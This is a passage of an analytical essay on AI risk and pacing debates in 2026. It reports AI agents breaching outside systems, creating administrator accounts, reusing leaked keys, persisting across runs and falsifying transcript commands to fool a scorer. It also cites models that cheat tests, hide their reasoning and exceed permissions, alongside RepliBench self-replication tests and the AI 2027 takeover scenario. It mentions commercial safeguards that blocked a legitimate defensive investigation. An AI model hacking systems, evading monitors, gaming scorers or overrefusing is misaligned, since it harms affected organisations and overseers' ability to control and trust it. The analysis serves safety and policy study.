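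### Surviving outside the developer

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested many of the abilities an AI would need to copy itself and keep running. Its tasks cover getting money and computing power, stealing model weights, installing them on other computers, and staying there. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task groups. The models could rent computers from cloud providers and steal weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would keep running.

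These results are from early 2025, and models have become much better at hacking since then. The results are therefore more useful for identifying the obstacles than for judging whether today's models can overcome them. Identity checks are an obstacle partly because AI has no accepted place in the economy. If companies routinely let AI agents open accounts and pay for services, this protection will weaken.

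Cost is another obstacle. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits in six days to analyse the incident. At that rate, a year of similar work would cost about $24 million. An escaped AI could do much less, or steal its computing power, but it would have difficulty paying for an operation on that scale without being noticed. A single attack is much cheaper. AISI puts the cost of a simulated attack with an open-weight model at $46.

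The July agents did not have to pay for anything because OpenAI supplied their computers. Most of the attack stopped when their runs ended, which supports the claim that an AI without its own resources can't easily keep going. However, some of the work continued after many of the agents had stopped. One coordinator passed its notes to an agent with more time left, and other agents set up a new message board two days after OpenAI had wiped the old one. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A group of agents can therefore pursue a goal for longer than any one of them can run, as long as the developer keeps starting new ones.

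That same day, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the cluster. The agents had no lasting control after that, but this is only weak evidence that they couldn't have gained it. They were trying to fool a scorer, and neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe a plan to survive outside the company. An AI that wanted to survive might have acted less conspicuously and looked for the model's weights first.

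### Public release and human gatekeepers

The breach shows that an AI can do harm without being publicly deployed. Internal testing may even have made the breach more likely, because OpenAI had removed safeguards that it uses in its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives customers, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. Keeping a model internal is therefore a poor substitute for restricting what it can do, although public release has its own risks because many more people would use the model.

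Other breaches in 2026 also happened during tests. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The OpenAI agents had also taken over a customer's test environment at the cloud provider Modal and used it to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards, so the July behaviour was not unique to one model.

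Some attempts to spread further still failed because the AI could write code but lacked the authority to add it to software that other people use. An agent used stolen access to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a misleading description that made it look harmless. The agent got the company's automatic testing system to run some of its code, but a person or an automated process closed the proposal, and the change never reached the company's products. In an AISI test, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code.

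This protection depends on who reviews the changes. If maintainers let AI approve most code, a misaligned AI may only have to persuade another AI. The maintainer's authority is therefore one barrier that economic integration could remove, even if the model's abilities didn't change.

A made-up calculation shows why such barriers matter even if breaches continue. Suppose there are 20 breaches a year, and the AI has a 10% chance of surviving each one. If a surviving AI has a 1% chance of taking power, the annual chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If wider integration raises the 1% to 20%, the annual chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Better security that halved the number of breaches would reduce this to 18%, so it wouldn't make up for the effect of greater integration. (The calculation assumes that the breaches are independent. Agents that share credentials clearly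 violate this assumption.)

### Staying inside the developer

A misaligned AI might not need to leave its developer's computers. It could hide there, interfere with monitoring, and influence the training of later models. This possibility weakens the protection that slow adoption offers, because AI companies tend to adopt their own models sooner than hospitals or governments do. The scenario *AI 2027* centers on this internal use of AI for research.

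The July agents had some of the necessary abilities. They gained control of a research cluster and found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators read the same transcripts, so more careful falsification could have misled them too.

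An AI hidden in this way would still need influence over the outside world to take power. It could gain that influence if companies and governments came to depend on the developer's models. Slow adoption outside the developer would delay this. The delay would give people longer to discover the AI, but only if somebody could inspect the developer's systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot". The agents wrote openly about their plans and crashed the service they were using. An AI that expected people to investigate would have reasons to avoid both, so a future warning may be harder to notice.

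### Losing control without a breach

Wide adoption of AI could also lead people to lose control, even if no AI breaks into anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures depend on people to create and spread ideas. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them.

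Suppose people do 80% of the work that keeps a government running. If half of them strike, the government loses 40% of its work. If AI takes over most of their jobs and people do only 10% of the work, the government loses only 5% when half of them strike. The workers may have the same legal right to strike, but it gives them much less power. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about taxes, comparing a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which depends less on its citizens' taxes.

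These changes can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour more automation, and AI-written media can make those laws more popular. Each organisation's decision to adopt AI may be sensible, because those that refuse will fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think that, even if no AI deceives anyone or plans a takeover, the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and eventually a catastrophe if people can no longer get what they need to live.

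The argument is weakest where it infers that people will have less control as the economy depends less on their labour. Pensioners and children keep many rights although economies need little of their labour, and people could go on owning companies and electing governments after AI had taken over most work. But workers and parents also defend the interests of pensioners and children, and if almost nobody's labour mattered, there would be no majority with economic power to do this. Ownership and voting might protect people, but only if AI-run institutions still had reasons to obey the laws behind them.

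Slow adoption helps against this danger because the danger comes from adoption itself. While people still do most of the work, governments have time to change how they raise taxes, spread the ownership of AI companies, and decide which powers people must keep. If they do none of this, slow adoption will only postpone the loss of control. A gradual loss may also be easy to ignore because it involves no single event, such as a breach, that somebody has to respond to.

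### Rivals, observers and defenders

Supporters of wide adoption reply that when many organisations use AI, no single system or company can easily dominate. A bank's AI can detect fraud by another AI, companies can compete with the largest developer, and outside users can notice when a model behaves strangely. They argue that limited adoption leaves the best AI with a few developers and makes everyone else less able to check them.

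Hugging Face could defend itself well because it already used AI and could run a capable model without another company's permission. Its security system used language models to pick out signs of the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish the investigation from an attack, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

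But large numbers of AI systems don't necessarily keep each other in check. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Most were copies of the same model, and they often wrote about helping their "peers". Suppose ten AI monitors each have an even chance of noticing an attack. All ten will miss about one attack in 1,000 if their chances are independent, but half of all attacks if they are copies that always make the same mistakes.

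Different developers' models would probably be more independent, although similar training could still give them similar faults. An organisation can also use AI for some purposes and keep people in charge of others. For example, it could let AI search its network for intruders but require a person to approve payments, changes to important code, and new permissions for AI agents. It would then get some of the defensive benefits of AI without giving a misaligned AI the authority it would need.

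## Slowing release or slowing development: the proposals of 2026

The Hugging Face breach showed that keeping a model from the public can't prevent every harm, and some researchers argued in 2026 that withholding models can make the worst outcomes more likely. Instead, they wanted developers to slow the building and internal use of new models. By November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for limits on the pace of development, while many of their employees doubted that the companies could safely release their newest models.

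### The case against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment* is a note from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It appeared around June 2026, when Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for four months without releasing it. The note advises developers not to delay a release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its main concerns are that a misaligned AI could take over and that a few people could use AI to seize power.

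1. A developer puts a new model to work internally, where it can do AI research by itself.
2. That model builds a stronger successor, and its own goals determine the successor's goals.
3. The developer releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the developer uses it internally, and the cycle begins again.
4. Once a model is strong enough to take over after release, people probably can't prevent its release for long.
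5. A safety check at public release therefore comes too late. People have to step in before a misaligned model automates research.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a model doing research shapes its successor's goals. AI already does part of this work. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that when developers train a model to follow a set of principles, an AI usually judges whether the model's actions follow them. A misaligned judge could reward the wrong actions many times before anybody noticed. But people still write the principles and can check a sample of the judgements, so today's models don't simply pass on their goals. The claim becomes much more convincing if AI does all the research and nobody can follow it.

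The note gives several reasons why people couldn't hold back a model strong enough to take over. The model might fake good behaviour, so nobody would see a reason to stop it. It might outmanoeuvre its opponents in the political fight over its release. Its usefulness would tempt rival companies and countries to release it. Even if none of this happened, the model might escape, or somebody might steal it and use it.

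The scenario *AI 2027*, which the same group published in 2025, illustrates the timing. In late 2027 a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, Agent-5 is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, so a check on that last system would come more than two years too late. The public's models are months behind, so only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which contributes to the failure to act. The scenario is a story, so it can show how the steps fit together but not how likely they are.

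Withholding a model also has drawbacks, according to the note. Society has less chance to understand the technology, power becomes more concentrated, outside researchers can study only weaker models, and the public goes without tools that might help people reason and coordinate better. The note's guess is that a limited programme like Glasswing misses most of these benefits of release.

A release delay of a given length matters more as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every *D* months and the public gets each model *L* months after the developer does, the internal model is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the public one. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month delay makes the internal model twice as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same delay would make it 16 times as capable.

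However, releasing models sooner would not let outsiders match developers, because developers also use far more computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, ten times what the $200-a-month subscription with the highest limit allows in that time. At public prices, the run would have cost about $1,250. A university could afford a few such runs, but not the thousands a developer can do.

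Earlier work had made parts of the same argument. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing a model just before release is too late, because by then somebody may have stolen it or misused it inside the company. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the source of the two early examples of the internal-public gap, described how a misaligned model could undermine a company's AI research from within. It also warned that a company could use internal models to gain power without anyone outside seeing it.

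### Misuse, rivals and laws on release

Criminals and terrorists can also use a public model, so delaying release might prevent misuse even if it does little to prevent takeover. The note reaches different conclusions about this for different periods.

| Period | Effect of delaying release on catastrophic misuse | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Good | Attackers have to wait for the first models that could help them cause a catastrophe |
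| Medium term | Unclear | Public use reveals what the models can do and equips more defenders |
| Long term | Probably bad | The worst threats may come from technologies that superintelligence invents, so it matters most how well society has managed the transition |

The note suggests that one to five years might count as the medium to long term in AI. It adds that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that refusing dangerous biology requests hurts defenders less than refusing dangerous cybersecurity requests.

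The note seriously considers a rival strategy, in which a developer would delay every release enough that its public models never led the field, and would give defenders the largest possible advantage. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years, but it would be expensive and require discipline. It would also leave society less prepared if a much stronger model reached the public anyway.

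The note rates the risk of global catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos Preview as quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it. But an early release could have done serious damage short of a global catastrophe. It would have given attackers a strong tool for finding flaws, and maintainers still had thousands of reported flaws to patch in November.

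Releasing a model can also speed up rivals' research, which the note considers plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Competitors can use the model to automate their own work, or train their models on its answers (distillation). Powerful AI then arrives sooner, and the leading developer has less of a lead to use for safety work. The note guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, and adds that developers can try to block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. The note gives no figures to support this guess, which matters a great deal. If release sped up every rival's internal research, it could bring forward the event described in the argument as the point of no return.

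By the same reasoning, the note suggests that laws that apply when a model is released may do more harm than good, though it presents this conclusion as far from certain. Among these laws, California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act contains the same requirements. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk, and requires evaluations and security measures before the developer can offer it in Europe.

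A report of this kind probably takes much less time than the months Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos Preview, so the laws may add little to the gap. Kwon and Casper found that the two state laws also provide for summaries of internal use. The note similarly objects that making developers liable for harm would not cover internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. A few weeks later, the Hugging Face breach showed that internal use can directly harm another company. Liability could therefore give developers a reason to be careful before release as well as after it.

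### Employees who think new models are unsafe to release

Five months after the note, pressure was growing in the opposite direction. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

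According to the sources, reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced models had also reportedly begun to hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But Pachocki had already publicly acknowledged part of the problem. OpenAI checks its alignment techniques mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down. In September, Pachocki wrote that the company could rely on this less and less, because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything.

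If these fears are justified, keeping the models internal is a poor response, because a model that can deceive its monitors would be especially dangerous if used for AI research. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed the main training run of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. By the note's reasoning, slower releases alone would widen the gap between internal and public models.

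Outsiders do learn something about withheld models from their results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, although Parekh reports that mathematicians were still debating what it had achieved. The public learns from such announcements that a strong model exists, but the developer chooses which abilities to display, and outsiders can't tell from a proof whether the model obeys its restrictions.

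### Proposals to slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the development of the models themselves, for two reasons. First, he said AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he feared that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the world's computing. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to control a lasting network of hijacked computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry and did not explain how he reached the figures.

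Amodei's plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to stop training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop it from stealing or distilling American models, so that a slowdown would not let China take the lead.

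Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do show these problems, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano also argued that extra time is worth more later, but Amodei uses this argument to recommend slowing down once the extra time has become valuable.

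Pachocki agrees that developers should slow down, but he is less sure that they can do it alone. He wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He thinks the best argument against them is that strong AI may be needed to protect computer systems and stop other AI from doing harm, so a careful developer that stops might leave the world with weaker defences.

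On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Sam Altman backed him. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, its perplexity is

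(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of a quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would account for more efficient training methods, whether a person or an AI found them. Such methods let a developer build a stronger model with the same chips.

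Pachocki listed the drawbacks himself, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports. Developers test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. More seriously, training a model to reason before it answers can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stop at the perplexity limit and keep adding capability in other ways. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to detect those gains.

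Some text is unpredictable, so there is a limit to how low a model's perplexity can go, but nobody knows what it is. If the limit were 3, an improvement from 6.2 to 6.1 would remove about 3% of the remaining distance, but an improvement from 3.2 to 3.1 would remove half of it. Regulators who didn't know the limit could mistake the second improvement for a trivial one.

### Support, refusals and the question of who decides

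Altman said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If companies did this, the gap between their internal and public capabilities would widen, and researchers would get no extra time for alignment work on the unreleased models.

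Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the companies to regulate themselves and is not legally enforceable.

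In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the companies set their own pace. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown could have protected its lead, whatever his motives. An outside body with power over all the companies would answer this objection better than any voluntary promise.

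Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved towards that position in November. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace frontier development more generally. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thought developers could build it safely.

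Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that wants to get around the requirements. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Pachocki had not said what the first common limit should be or when it should take effect.

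An agreement not to rush may be easier to reach than it seems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If a world that your country leads is worth 1, a shared world is worth *c*, and extinction is worth 0, then when the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth 0.9*c*. You therefore do better to hold back as long as *c* is more than about 0.56. But if the rival rushes, you do better to rush as well.

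Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a credible promise can change both the expectation and the choice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits this pattern because it offers to adopt stronger safeguards if rivals do. The example no longer holds if one side thinks the danger of extinction is small, since that side will rush whatever the other does.

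### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped different kinds of work in 2026. The dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Development |
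| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Development and testing |
| By 25 September | OpenAI said it would pause its other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Development and internal use |
| 28 September | Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |

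OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. That decision alone would have left the company free to keep using the model for research. The September pause also covered internal use, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

The interruption to public releases was short. By 25 November, less than two months after the planned October release, OpenAI had evidently resumed enough work to bring out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it sold at the same price per token as Anthropic's Fable 5.2. These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks while it repairs its safeguards. They are weak evidence of what would happen if every developer stopped for a year, because rivals kept working and nobody had time to build up a large stock of better chips and methods.

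### Whether a pause stores up a bigger jump

A longer pause could create an overhang of its own. If developers stop training large models while chip factories keep producing and researchers keep finding better methods, the first models after the pause could be far stronger than the last ones before it. *We’re Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and responsible scaling policies, warns that such an "unpause" could bring much faster progress than if there had been no pause, and a more intense international race. The unpause could come when a ban is lifted or when developers find a scaling method it does not cover.

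Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a two-year pause would allow three halvings, making the same computers eight times as effective. If we also assume, for illustration, that developers' computing power doubled every year, it would grow fourfold. Together, these gains could produce a 32-fold jump in effective computing power on the day the pause ended.

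Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them and experiments need computing power. If the halving time were 16 months instead of 8 and nobody added computers, the increase over two years would be only about 2.8-fold. The size of the overhang therefore depends heavily on what the pause covers. A ban on large training runs alone would leave most of it in place, as would a limit on perplexity that ignored improvements made after the main training run.

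How a pause ends matters as much. Carlsmith would rather have developers meet a safety standard before each new stage than have one long stop followed by an unrestricted race. A 32-fold increase is five doublings, so a regulator could allow one doubling at a time and require tests before the next. As in the earlier illustration of stored capability, separate steps would do less damage than one jump.

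Gradual restarts work only if everyone follows them. At the estimated rate of progress, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Because the estimate is uncertain, it could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. Governments can watch data centres and chip factories, but they can hardly check whether a rival state is quietly improving its methods. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

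Carlsmith puts the ordinary risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation or its future at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, each year of delay has to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He thinks early alignment research could easily do this. But his figures assume that a pause has no side effects, so they leave out any danger from an overhang. If a year of research reduced the risk by two points and the jump after the pause added one and a half, the net reduction would be only half a point, and the pause might no longer be worthwhile.

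Restraint can also concentrate power, which worries Carlsmith more than the overhang does. To enforce a pause worldwide, governments might merge AI development into one project or monitor researchers very closely. A safety regulator within one country poses less of this risk, because it can approve models without owning any.

### Five levers

The proposals use five different levers. In the earlier equation, slowing development holds down *I*, the capability of the best internal model, while delaying release holds down *P*, the capability of the best public model. The last two columns of the table show how useful each lever is, first if delay mainly gives people time, then if it mainly builds up an overhang.

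| Lever | Internal-public gap | Adoption gap | If delay protects | If overhang endangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow training | Narrows if public releases continue | Grows more slowly, so users can catch up | Good: more time before each new danger | Good if it covers chips and methods and ends in stages; otherwise it may create a larger jump |
| Limit internal use | Narrows, because the developer no longer uses its best model | Little direct effect | Good: slows automated research | Mostly good, but leaves a finished model that someone could quickly put to use |
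| Delay release | Widens while development continues | Stays smaller until the release, then jumps | Good against near-term misuse | Bad: hides progress and makes the next public step bigger |
| Speed general adoption | Little direct effect; may widen if revenue pays for faster development | Narrows | Mostly bad: less time to prepare and more dependence on AI | Good: people use up the stock gradually and gain experience |
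| Speed defensive adoption | Unchanged, though chosen defenders get closer to the frontier | Narrows for defensive work | Good: puts the time to use | Good: a jump does less damage |

Adopting defenses faster helps under both views, because completed repairs are useful whether capability spreads slowly or arrives suddenly. It needs no treaty, because a hospital that installs patches automatically is safer regardless of what its suppliers' rivals do. But it helps little against a misaligned model inside a developer, unless the developer also uses the defensive tools on its own systems.

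Slowing training also makes sense under both views, but its conditions are harder to meet. The slowdown has to bind the main competitors, cover improvements made after the main training run, and end in stages. A company that slows alone gains time for its own research but may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Limits on internal use need fewer partners, since a company can decide immediately, on its own, not to let an untested model write training code. But it may then lose its best model's help with alignment research, which Pachocki thinks will increasingly depend on AI.

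Delaying release and speeding up general adoption each look good under one view and bad under the other, so their value depends on the particular model. A short delay makes sense when defenders are using the time and the developer is not racing ahead internally. A delay could also slow development a little by reducing revenue, but a company with Anthropic's reserves could keep training models for years. General adoption is safest in work where people can reverse mistakes, and most dangerous where it removes human approval of important decisions.

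Developers can combine limits on release with limits on development. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that once models are nearly or fully able to automate AI research, companies should release each one before using it for that research. This would reverse the usual order, in which employees use a model for months before anybody else can examine it, and outsiders would find some of its faults while the stakes were lower. A company could block the model's most dangerous cyber and biological abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable, and also block its use for frontier AI research so that rivals gained less from it. Releasing first would not be safe for a model that might escape or cause a catastrophe in its first week of use, and the note adds that such a model might be too dangerous to train.
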